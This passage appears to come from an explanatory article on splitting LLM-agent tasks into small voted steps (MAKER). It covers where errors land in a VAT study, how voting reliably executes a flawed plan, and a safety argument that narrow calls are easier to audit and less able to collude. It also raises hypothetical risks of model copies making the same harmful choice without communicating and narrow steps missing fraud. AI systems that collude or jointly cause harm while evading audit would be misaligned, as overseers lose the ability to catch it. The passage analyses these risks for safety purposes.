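Dividing a task further can also move the errors elsewhere. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, a pilot study from 2026, had models work out the value-added tax on transactions. A single agent produced 49 wrong results, two intermediate divisions produced 34 each, and the finest division produced 46. In 39 of those 46 cases, the first mistake occurred in the last step, where one call combined the results of all the others. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER as an example of its own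 principle of dividing a task and cross-checking the parts, but notes that MAKER's voting is random repetition, unlike the deterministic checks in the paper's theory.

### Carrying out a harmful plan correctly

Voting on each step makes the system more likely to carry out its plan as written, so if the plan is harmful, voting makes the harm more likely. For example, if the shop's instructions start the 30-day refund period from the wrong date, every call may apply them correctly and vote for a payment that the shop never meant to allow.

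Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless expect small steps to make AI systems safer. A call with a narrow task receives little information and can change little, so developers can isolate and audit it more easily. This is also the argument for version B, and it doesn't depend on voting. They add that separate calls have less opportunity to collude, and that small models, which they consider less dangerous, can handle most of the steps. Their experiment showed that a small model can carry out every step of this puzzle, but it didn't test whether the system was safer. Copies of one model can also make the same harmful choice without communicating, because they have the same parameters.

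Narrow steps can hide a harm that a model with a wider view might notice. Suppose one call approves an impostor's request to change the card, and another decides on the refund weeks later. The second call receives no information that would make it vote against the refund.
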